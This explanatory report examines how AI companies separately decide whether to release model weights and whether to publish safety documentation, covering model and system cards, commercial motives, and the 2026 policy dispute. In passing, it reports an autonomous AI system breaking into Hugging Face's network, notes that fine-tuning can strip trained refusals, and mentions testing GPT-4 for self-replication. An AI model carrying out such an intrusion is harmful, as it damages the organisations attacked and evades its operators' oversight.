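# Publishing model weights and publishing safety documentation: two separate decisions by AI companies

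## What weights and system cards each make public

After training a model, an AI company makes two decisions about what to release. It decides whether anyone may download the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. It also decides what to publish about the model's safety, including the tests it ran, the results, the protections it added, and the risks it thinks remain. A company can do either without the other, though discussions of "open" and "closed" AI tend to treat them as one decision.

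Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer publishes nothing about its data, code or safety. A closed-weight model stays on servers its developer controls, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests.

A model card is a public report on the model itself, apart from any product built around it. A system card is a developer's public report on a model as deployed, including its safety tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Companies do not always follow this usage, and some publish the same material under other titles, so "safety report" is a more convenient term for all of these documents.

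### What a downloader receives

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives fairly exact figures for what users download. OpenAI released these two open-weight models on 5 August 2025. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters, or individual weights, in a file of 60.8 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). The file is that small because OpenAI compresses most of the parameters to 4.25 bits each, so 114.7 billion of them take up about 57 GiB. This lets the model fit on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on as little as 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

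Weights can't be run without the architecture, which specifies how a computer combines them. Both gpt-oss models use an architecture called a mixture of experts. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 small sub-networks called experts. For every token (a word or part of one), a router scores all 128 and picks the four with the highest scores. A softmax function converts those four scores into shares that add up to one, and the layer combines the four outputs in those proportions. The larger model therefore uses only about 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. OpenAI published the architecture along with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a guide to the chat format it used in training.

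Developers also decide what others may do with the weights they release. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use and modification, and added a usage policy. Some other developers allow less. Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used platform for sharing models, told the US government in 2024 that releases on such platforms range from fully permissive to research-only.

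The download does not include the training data, which OpenAI describes in a few sentences as trillions of tokens of text, focused on science, coding and general knowledge and filtered to remove hazardous biology. OpenAI also withheld some of its test material. To estimate the worst an attacker could do, it fine-tuned copies of the larger model (trained them further on chosen data) for harmful tasks, then published the results but not the copies.

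People who download a model's weights may first miss the safeguards that its host ran around it. Model-level safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing harmful requests, are in the weights and come with the download, though fine-tuning can remove them. Service-level safeguards are run by whoever hosts the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists several for an image generator that people used through ChatGPT. ChatGPT declined some requests before they reached the image model and rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures. Classifiers, small programs that sort content, checked users' messages, and blocklists caught particular words. Other classifiers checked the finished image and could block it. None of these safeguards were in the image model's weights. OpenAI hired testers to attack the system through both ChatGPT and the API, and warned that results could differ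 between the two because the safeguards sometimes did.

OpenAI tells developers using gpt-oss that in some contexts they will have to build extra safeguards to match those in its own products.

### Open-weight and open-source

A model's weights are closer to a finished product than to source code. Someone who has them can modify the model, but cannot repeat the training without the data and the training code. Many people call any downloadable model "open source", which causes confusion because in software the term implies that others can inspect a program's source and rebuild the program from it.

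*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) calls a model "downloadable" when the developer withholds components such as the training dataset, and "fully open" when every component is available. Its examples of fully open models come from groups founded on openness. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, released GPT-J and GPT-Neo along with the Pile, the dataset used to train them, and BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, developed BLOOM in the open. By these definitions, gpt-oss is downloadable but not fully open. The letters "oss" usually stand for open-source software, but OpenAI describes the models as "open-weight".

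*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) still found no consensus on what "open source" means for AI, and criticized misuse of the term. Hugging Face recommended that the US government consider at least three components when judging openness: the datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. "Open-weight" is a more precise term because it refers only to the availability of the weights.

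### What a reader of a system card receives

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the company tested GPT-4, a closed-weight language model, and what it did about the results, but doesn't include a model that readers can run. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields including chemistry, disinformation and law, to probe the model for weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests of how often the model invented facts, the launch version scored 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 model on general questions, and 29 points better on tasks where it had to stick to a supplied text. OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet.

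OpenAI's system card included information that no one could have obtained by downloading the finished model. OpenAI compared two versions, one with minimal safety measures and one ready for launch, and reported dangerous answers from the first that the second mostly refused to give. Ordinary users only had access to the second version, so the card showed the public some of what the safety training had changed.

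The system card also has large gaps, several of which OpenAI acknowledges. It excludes custom fine-tuning and image input, and OpenAI states that it is not comprehensive. OpenAI chose the sample answers to illustrate particular harms and calls them cherry-picked, so they don't show how often such answers occur. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), an independent comparison of eight documents from four companies, identifies different weaknesses. The poorer documents state a confident conclusion without giving the rule the company used to reach it, the conditions under which it elicited the model's abilities, or the exact version it tested. The evidence that mattered most to the decision often stays inside the company. This criticism is fair, though Samadi worked from public documents and could not assess the quality of the unpublished evidence.

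### Where the two practices come from

Model cards began as something much smaller. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages to go with any trained model. They were reacting to cases like that of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT whose face commercial recognition software failed to detect. She and her collaborators went on to show that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had had no document that would have warned them. The proposed card has nine headings:

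- model details
- intended use
- factors, such as demographic groups or lighting conditions, that may affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The main part of a model card is the quantitative section, where the developer reports error rates for each group and for combinations of groups instead of one average. Mitchell and colleagues made two concessions in their proposal that have lasted. They accepted that developers might be unable to provide details of training data, and they said that the card should not force anyone to reveal proprietary techniques. Developers adopted the practice unevenly. *MetaGAI* (2026), citing an earlier analysis of a large number of cards, reports that the evaluation and limitation sections are often missing or incomplete.

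The system card grew out of dissatisfaction with the model card's scope. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot on 23 February of that year, covering how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta reasoned that products combine several models with other software and with human reviewers. The same image classifier might flag harmful pictures in one system and recommend holiday photographs in another, so a card about the classifier would give a user little information about either system. OpenAI adopted the form for DALL·E 2, an image generator that it began showing to a limited group in April 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). In March 2023 OpenAI (2023) included a system card in its technical report on GPT-4, and that card strongly influenced later system cards for language models. System cards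 have since grown much longer, and Samadi gives the length of Anthropic's Claude 4 system card as 124 pages.

The episode that made publishing weights controversial also dates from 2019. OpenAI released the four sizes of its language model GPT-2 from smallest to largest over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Some researchers objected to this approach and others recommended it. Solaiman reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that restricted access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for the largest models from the largest companies.

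Her answer to the "open or closed" dispute was to replace it with a range of six options:

1. Fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2.
3. Hosted access, where users type into an interface on the developer's servers.
4. Access through the cloud or an API, which lets outsiders build on the model and sometimes fine-tune it.
5. Downloadable.
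6. Fully open.

The options overlap somewhat, since a staged release is a timetable that can end at any of the others. Solaiman also sorts what a developer can release into three groups, which is more useful here: the model itself, materials that help outsiders analyse its risks, and materials for replicating it. Weights fall in the first group and evaluation results in the second. A company can release one without the other, and her scheme allowed for this before most public debate did.

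Two years later Solaiman and colleagues further distinguished between releasing a component and making it accessible. Anyone can download weights posted on a website, but only people with the right hardware can run them. The researchers calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs eight high-end GPUs even in compressed form. At about $25,000 each, the GPUs cost roughly $200,000, before the cost of servers. The uncompressed form needs eleven, or twelve to use its full capacity for long inputs. By comparison, anyone with a web browser could use GPT-4, whose weights were not public. A model with private weights can therefore be more accessible than one with public weights, although a small open-weight model like gpt-oss-20b needs much less hardware. Similarly, a public safety report informs few people if it is sparse or hard to find.

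### Why gpt-oss has a model card

OpenAI issued system cards for GPT-4 and DALL·E 3, and it still uses the name for hosted products, as in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026). It deliberately called the gpt-oss document a model card instead, explaining that many different parties will build and maintain the systems in which these models run and decide for themselves how to keep those systems safe.

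The explanation fits a footnote in the GPT-4 card, where OpenAI says the "system" includes use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. When other people run a model on their own hardware, OpenAI doesn't control access or monitor for abuse. It could therefore describe the weights and the tests it ran on them, but there was no single system to describe. A hospital that runs gpt-oss behind strict filters and a hobbyist who runs it without any have the same model card, but they would need different system cards, which only they could write.

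However, the name "model card" does not indicate how long or serious a document is. The gpt-oss model card includes results on biological and cyber risk, a kind of result that Mitchell and colleagues did not have in mind.

### Four combinations

Since each decision has two basic outcomes, there are four cases.

| | Safety results published | Safety results not published |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights open** | gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | xAI's Grok, March 2024 (probable) |
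| **Weights closed** | GPT-4, from March 2023 | GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023 |

OpenAI published the weights and the card for gpt-oss together. GPT-4 appears twice because its status changed when OpenAI published its system card in March 2023. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it. Solaiman and colleagues list GPT-4 as closed-weight in 2025. Every model starts in the bottom right-hand cell, with neither weights nor a card published, and some stay there.

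Grok is the least certain of the four. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its weights as a torrent, which lets users' computers share a file without a central host. Hugging Face cites the case and observes that weights can be distributed with or without documentation. The case shows how weights can reach the public without an accompanying report, but it does not prove that xAI published no safety results elsewhere, which would be hard to establish.

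A single release can also fall into more than one cell of the table. OpenAI published results for the harmful test versions of gpt-oss but not their weights, while the weights of the original model are public and stored on thousands of computers.

### What each decision commits a company to

The two decisions differ most in whether a company can reverse them. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that after release it can neither add protections to the copies people hold nor revoke anyone's access. Hugging Face notes that hosting platforms can attach warnings to a model, restrict who may download it or remove it, and that removal drastically reduces availability. But these measures only slow the supply of new copies, and they don't apply to torrents, which have no hosting platform. Companies also don't always control when their weights become public. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer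 its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days in. Staged release helps mainly because it divides one irreversible step into several. OpenAI could have stopped after releasing any size of GPT-2, though it could not have recalled the sizes already released.

A company can correct a safety report more easily than released weights. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, it published an addendum to the existing system card covering the new risks, and Samadi notes that Meta's 2026 report on its Muse Spark model has a changelog. Publishing a report is still not fully reversible, because readers cannot unlearn a detail that should have stayed private, but an error in a report does not keep running on other people's computers as a flaw in released weights can.

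Closed-weight models can change without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, so a report on a hosted model can go out of date within weeks. A downloaded file does not change, so a report on published weights remains accurate for the original file, but not for fine-tuned copies.

Publishing weights and publishing safety documentation also place burdens on different people. For a closed-weight model, the developer buys or rents the machines, watches for abuse and charges customers to recover the money; in early 2025 GPT-4 cost $10 per million input tokens. With open weights, the developer still pays for training, which took 2.1 million GPU hours for gpt-oss-120b, but whoever runs the model has to provide the hardware, electricity and safeguards. Misuse harms people who had no part in either decision. A safety report places almost no burden on its readers. The developer pays for the tests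 and experts, and may be embarrassed by poor results. It also runs some risk of helping attackers. Meta warned in 2022 that too much detail in a system card could let them reverse-engineer the system.

Weights are most informative to people with the skill and equipment to experiment on them. These people can run tests that the developer never ran, but they cannot tell from the weights which tests the developer did run or why it judged the results acceptable. A report can give the developer's version of events to a regulator, a hospital administrator or someone whom a model has treated badly, all of whom Mitchell and colleagues had listed among the intended readers.

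Developers learn less about how a model is used when they release its weights, because they cannot see the requests of people who run it on their own computers. Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI gave an early version to a small group of users. Because their requests passed through its own servers, OpenAI could analyse more than 100,000 of them. About 3,500 of the images showed public figures, in some cases when the request had not named one. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a filter on the finished images.

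## Why companies publish the weights of some models and not others

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model and can no longer charge everyone who runs it. Companies that accept this usually earn their money from something else or have little business to lose. Executives give some of their reasons in public, while journalists, analysts and competitors infer others that are often less flattering and usually based on weaker evidence.

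### Selling chips and cloud services

In 2002 the software engineer Joel Spolsky described a strategy he called "commoditising your complement", in which a company makes one product cheap or free to sell more of another that goes with it. Printers and ink are complements, because people who buy more of one need more of the other. In 2026 the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, applied Spolsky's idea to Chinese AI firms. It cited the earlier example of Android, which Google gave to phone makers and which entrenched Google's search engine.

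Nvidia sells the GPUs on which most AI models run, and it also publishes its own models, including a family of language models called Nemotron. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, gave two reasons in ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*. The first is that Nvidia needs to build models to know what future chips should do. For example, it trained its larger models in a 4-bit number format because its next generation of chips, Blackwell, would have fast 4-bit hardware. Releasing the models also exposes them to outside users, which makes it harder for Nvidia's researchers to fool themselves about the models' quality. The second is that any team that builds on an open model may later buy computing power.

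Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the same connection in August 2025, when he told investors that open models had "really fueled the adoption of AI in enterprises around the world", CIO Dive reported. In later results, Nvidia claimed that four competing hosting companies, all Nvidia customers, had cut AI costs by up to ten times by running open models on its Blackwell chips.

Nvidia plausibly has a defensive motive too, though this is an inference and its executives don't mention it in these statements. According to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, Chinese open-weight models increasingly run well on other companies' chips, and DeepSeek has reportedly trained an upcoming model entirely on Huawei's. Developers who adopt those models could stop using Nvidia's hardware, and Nemotron gives them a reason to stay.

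Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the weights of its Qwen models. In November 2025 an interviewer at the University of Hong Kong asked its chairman, Joe Tsai, how the company made money by being so generous. "We don't make money from AI, that's the answer," Tsai said, referring to the models themselves. A few months later, in remarks that appear in Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he said the money comes from customers who rent Alibaba's servers to train, adapt and run their models. He thought companies that only develop models would find it harder to profit from open ones than companies that also sell cloud services.

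The arrangement works because running a large model requires expensive GPUs and people who can install, update and debug the software, and many customers would rather pay someone else to do it. Tsai compared this to staying in a hotel instead of building one. Rai (2026) adds that Alibaba's cloud gives Qwen a reach among companies in Southeast Asia and Africa that many rivals lack.

Alibaba (2026) reported in August that quarterly revenue from AI cloud and computing services was $7.1 billion, up 45% on a year earlier. It also said that Qwen's popularity was creating "cloud monetization opportunities". The growth fits Tsai's account but doesn't prove it, since demand for AI computing was rising in many places and the results don't separate customers whom Qwen attracted from other customers.

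### Winning developers and arriving late

A developer who has fine-tuned one Qwen model and built tools around it will find the next Qwen easier to adopt than another company's model. If enough developers stay with Qwen, the family becomes a standard. Tsai told Computer Weekly in 2025 that publishing a model made it easier to build an ecosystem, which would drive demand for AI.

Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, gives a figure of 151,448 on Hugging Face alone, 2.6 times the total for Meta's models. Permissive licences help developers build on a model. Among open releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. Nvidia replaced its own licences with a shared one from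 the Linux Foundation. Catanzaro says that developers trust a steady programme of releases more than any single model.

Newcomers need attention more urgently. DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recounts that DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store and that within days Nvidia's shares had fallen by almost 20%. An unknown company selling access to a closed model would have had trouble persuading foreign businesses even to test it. DeepSeek says it aims to develop artificial general intelligence through open models. Market entry is an outsider's explanation of its choice, though the two motives could both apply.

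Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up founded in March 2023, also publishes the weights of its most capable models. Its Kimi K2 Thinking has more than a trillion parameters, and the download exceeds 600 GB. One enthusiast ran a compressed version on a personal computer, but it generated only half a token per second. Most users therefore need a company to host the model, and Moonshot is one they can choose. It can attract customers by publishing the weights and still sell many of them access.

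The success of newcomers put pressure on established firms to publish weights. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models until the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarises an analysis from Stanford University, attributes the reversal to competition from permissively licensed models.

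### Buyers who need their own copy

Some customers can't send their data to another company's servers, or won't risk a supplier changing the model or its price. Mistral, a French start-up that publishes open-weight models, signed Nvidia's open letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that organisations want to control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid becoming "locked into a single provider".

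A supplier outside China has an extra advantage with these buyers. Several people told Understanding AI that their organisations could not use Qwen or other Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. Running a model offline stops it from sending data to its developer, but some companies also worry that its output has been compromised, and they can't rule that out without the training data. Mistral's was the only open model from outside China in the top 25 of the leaderboard that the Stanford researchers examined. Mistral probably benefits from this gap in the market.

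Hugging Face found another reason to keep a capable model in-house in July 2026, when an autonomous AI system broke into part of its network. To reconstruct the attack, its staff needed an AI model to read a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

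The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own servers. The analysis would normally take days, but the team finished it in hours with the model, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company. The attackers later turned out to be agents from OpenAI.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it drew a modest lesson from the episode: security teams should vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. It said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed-model companies could partly address the problem by loosening filters for approved investigators, but the investigators would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside company during a breach.

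### National competition

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave several reasons for publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. He said that people should be able to control and modify their own AI when they need to, that local use has obvious privacy benefits, and that the release would encourage research. He also wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the statement.

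National competition was one of OpenAI's stated motives. Altman did not name China in that statement, but the Stanford researchers saw the release as a direct response to Chinese competition. They also noted that the US government had described open models as a strategic asset in its AI Action Plan a month earlier.

By then Chinese developers had a small lead in downloads, according to two counts. The Stanford analysis gives them 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. The Manhattan Institute cites Hugging Face's own figures of 41% and 36.5% for February 2025 to February 2026. The two periods overlap by six months, so growth alone can't explain why the second pair of shares is so much higher, and the counts probably cover different sets of models.

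Chinese developers are further ahead in which models people build on and use. Stanford found that 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 started from a Chinese model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese labs handled more than 45% of weekly tokens. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care more about price than most, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use.

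### What a company gains and loses

These motives don't explain why a company would publish one model and withhold another, but the effect on price helps explain it. When weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, including large cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft and specialists like Together AI and Fireworks. The Manhattan Institute observes that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer then can't recover much of its training cost by charging more than other hosts.

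The South China Morning Post reported that closed-model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic earned margins of about 40% to 50%, while Alibaba's cloud business earned single-digit margins. Alibaba's cloud margin had risen to about 12% by August 2026. The comparison is rough because a cloud business sells many things besides AI models, but it gives some idea of what exclusive control of a model's weights is worth.

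On commercial grounds alone, a company should publish a model's weights when

**C + A > M + R**

- **C** is the extra profit from complements, such as chips or cloud services.
- **A** is the value of wider adoption, including developers' loyalty and future sales.
- **M** is the margin the company loses on hosted use.
- **R** is the cost of the help that the weights give to rivals.

The lost margin depends on how much the price falls and how many customers leave:

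**M = Q(p − c) − q(s − c)**

Here Q is the quantity the company sells while the model is closed, and p is the price. After publishing the weights, it sells quantity q at a lower price s. Computing costs c per unit in both cases.

Suppose a company sells access to its most capable model at $10 per million tokens, of which computing costs $5. It sells 100 million of these million-token units a year, for a margin of $500 million. If it publishes the weights, rival hosts push the price down to $5.50 and take 60% of the business. The company then earns 50 cents on each of 40 million units, or $20 million, so M, the annual margin it loses by publishing, is $480 million.

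The company also has a smaller model, which costs 30 cents per million tokens to run and sells for 40 cents. The company sells 200 million units, for a margin of $20 million. After publication, the price falls to 32 cents and the company keeps half the customers, so its margin falls to $2 million and M is only $18 million.

A third case is a start-up with a flagship as good as the first company's but hardly any customers. It sells 2 million units at the same $10 and would still sell 2 million at $5.50, so its margin falls from $10 million to $1 million. The table adds values for the other three quantities, which are also invented.

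| Invented figures, $ million a year | Established company's flagship | Its smaller model | Start-up's flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from complements (C) | 150 | 40 | 10 |
| Adoption (A) | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total gain** | **250** | **70** | **70** |
| Lost margin (M) | 480 | 18 | 9 |
| Help to rivals (R) | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total loss** | **680** | **28** | **29** |
| Better choice | Keep closed | Publish | Publish |

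The established company should keep its flagship closed and publish the smaller model. The start-up should publish its flagship, since it has little margin to lose and its rivals already have equally good models. A chip maker that earns almost nothing from hosting would also have a very small M, and its C would be large because every host needs chips.

But the smaller model can't be too good. If a tenth of the flagship's customers switched to the free model, the company would lose another $50 million in margin, raising its total loss to $78 million. That is more than the $70 million it gains, so it should no longer publish. An established company therefore has a reason to keep the models it gives away clearly weaker than the ones it sells.

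Licences can also change the calculation. Moonshot's terms for its newest model, Kimi K3, can require partners with more than $20 million in annual sales to share up to 30% of revenue, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its 'open' AI model*. In the invented example, a host that gave up 30% of its revenue would have to charge at least $7.14 to cover $5 of computing. If all 100 million units sold at that price, the developer would collect about $2.14 on each, either as a fee from other hosts or as its own margin. M would fall from $480 million to about $286 million. Publishing the flagship still wouldn't be worthwhile, but the same terms could make publishing worthwhile for a company whose expected gains and losses were closer.

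The inequality does not include harm to the public. Companies may consider that harm separately by asking how much danger a release would add, given what is already available.

### How companies divide their models

OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in the same week that it launched its closed flagship, GPT-5. Altman compared the larger gpt-oss model to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The open models were good at mathematics and coding but poor at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the larger one answered 16.8% correctly and the smaller 6.7%, while the closed GPT-5.1 answered 50% correctly. A customer who needed a general assistant would still have had a reason to pay OpenAI. Google similarly offers its Gemma models for download but keeps Gemini on its own servers.

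Alibaba is moving towards the same split. By late 2025 it had published good Qwen models at almost every size up to 235 billion parameters, but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed. It also published the full weights of its video models Wan 2.1 and 2.2, which were downloaded over 30 million times, but offered version 2.5 and its successors only as a paid service. The newsletter AI Central reports that more than 100 developers backed an unsuccessful request for the 2.5 weights, and connects the switch to a paid service with Alibaba's target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years.

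People familiar with Alibaba's plans told The Next Web that its next open Qwen model would still be downloadable, but that the largest commercial users would need to negotiate a paid agreement. Alibaba had not yet decided what percentage to charge. Now that it has attracted developers, it seems to be looking for ways to charge those who earn the most from its models.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have been the main exceptions, since both publish their strongest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026 and came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Publishing these models fits the inequality, since both companies have more to gain from attention than they can lose in margins, but this may change. As Moonshot's sales grow, so does the margin it gives up with each release,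 and the revenue-sharing terms on Kimi K3 suggest that the company is aware of this.

Open models remain somewhat behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Decoder connects this gap to the difference between open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models had public weights and the leading American ones did not. The gap measures the open-weight lag only indirectly, and Chinese developers' limited access to advanced chips may explain part of it. The UK's AI Security Institute made a more direct comparison on cyber tasks and found that the best open Chinese models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

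### Distillation and older models

The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading American labs don't open even their older models, in part because they fear distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Publishing these models would seem to lose the labs little revenue, because if open models catch up within a year, a closed model from two years ago should have little commercial value left.

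Rivals can distill a closed model too, by sending it large numbers of requests. But the developer can limit those requests, charge for them, and ban suspicious accounts. Someone with the weights can generate as much training material as their computers allow, and the developer can't stop them. They can also read the model's unfiltered reasoning, which closed services often hide. Mowshowitz considered distillation the main practical drawback of releasing gpt-oss. He predicted that Chinese companies would build on the models and reverse-engineer OpenAI's methods, and he criticised OpenAI for leaving this danger out of its model card.

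American officials claim that distillation through closed services is already common. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable. The Manhattan Institute reports that several agencies, including the National Security Agency, warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling on an industrial scale. If the officials are right, keeping weights private has slowed distillation but not prevented it.

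The fear is harder to justify for very old models. A company that wants outputs to train on can get better ones from Kimi K3 than from an older, weaker closed model. The old weights might still reveal methods that the developer uses in its current products, so some risk remains, but it should be much smaller. Companies may also gain so little from publishing an outdated model that even a small risk, or the work of preparing the release, deters them.

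The Manhattan Institute wants to reward labs for publishing weights. American labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without being accused of colluding. Under the institute's proposal, labs that claim this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular.

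The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without revealing so much that they endanger the labs' intellectual property. The institute concedes that few models may meet these conditions. There may be very few, because a model that can beat the best Chinese releases is probably one that American labs are still selling at a good margin.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

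These commercial choices became a political dispute because of Kimi K3. Reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models prompted the letter that Mistral signed. It appeared on 24 July 2026 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. CBS News later counted more than 70 companies, and Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 organisations by 3 August. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, while Anthropic did not sign.

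The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training it themselves, and that competition among hosts and developers lowers prices. They accept that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models create a few single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want laws on distillation to target unlawful extraction from closed models without limiting the technique itself, which developers also use legitimately.

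Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later on the company's website. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

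Amodei's greatest worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States. He thought that whether that government published the weights didn't affect this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army and security services. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and badly aligned models. For these dangers, he thought open weights could be riskier, because safeguards are hard to apply to them and no one can withdraw them. But he thought banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

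He instead proposed tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei mainly disagreed with the signatories about defence. They expect broad access to help defenders, but he thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

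The Hugging Face case supports the signatories on cybersecurity, because a defender with a good model worked as fast as the attacker. It has little bearing on biology, because defenders can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software fix. Each side could be right about the field it has in mind.

The signatories' commercial interests are also relevant. Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of open models would increase chip sales for firms like Nvidia. *Cui Bono*, by AI Central, made a similar point about Anthropic, since chip controls and action against distillation would protect its investment in closed models. Neither point shows that the arguments are wrong. Signing the letter also didn't oblige anyone to publish weights, so OpenAI and Google could support it while keeping their most capable models closed.

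## Meta's releases in 2026: one company, both decisions

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it kept the first model of its new Muse family closed. Its best model was closed when it signed the July letter in favour of open weights. In October, it published the weights of a later Muse version. It issued safety documents for both the closed Muse model and the open one.

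### From Llama to Muse

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case for open weights in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little, and that a widely used open model would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's platform. He also thought open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

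A year later he qualified this position. In a short letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He also told investors that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors.

If Meta is withholding a model's weights for safety reasons, it should publish them once it has dealt with the dangers, but if the reason is competition, it should publish them once rivals have little to gain.

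Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI ecosystem while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. The last Llama generation also damaged Meta's credibility. According to Fortune (2026), Meta admitted that some of Llama 4's benchmark scores came from special versions it never released, and the downloadable version did not perform as well.

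### Muse Spark, April: closed, with a long report

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The model ran Meta's AI assistant, and a few selected users could try it through an API. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as the first Meta model without open weights. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking service, gave it 52 points on its index, placing it among the top five models tested. The better of the two earlier Llama 4 models scored 18. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, said the company had "plans to open-source future versions".

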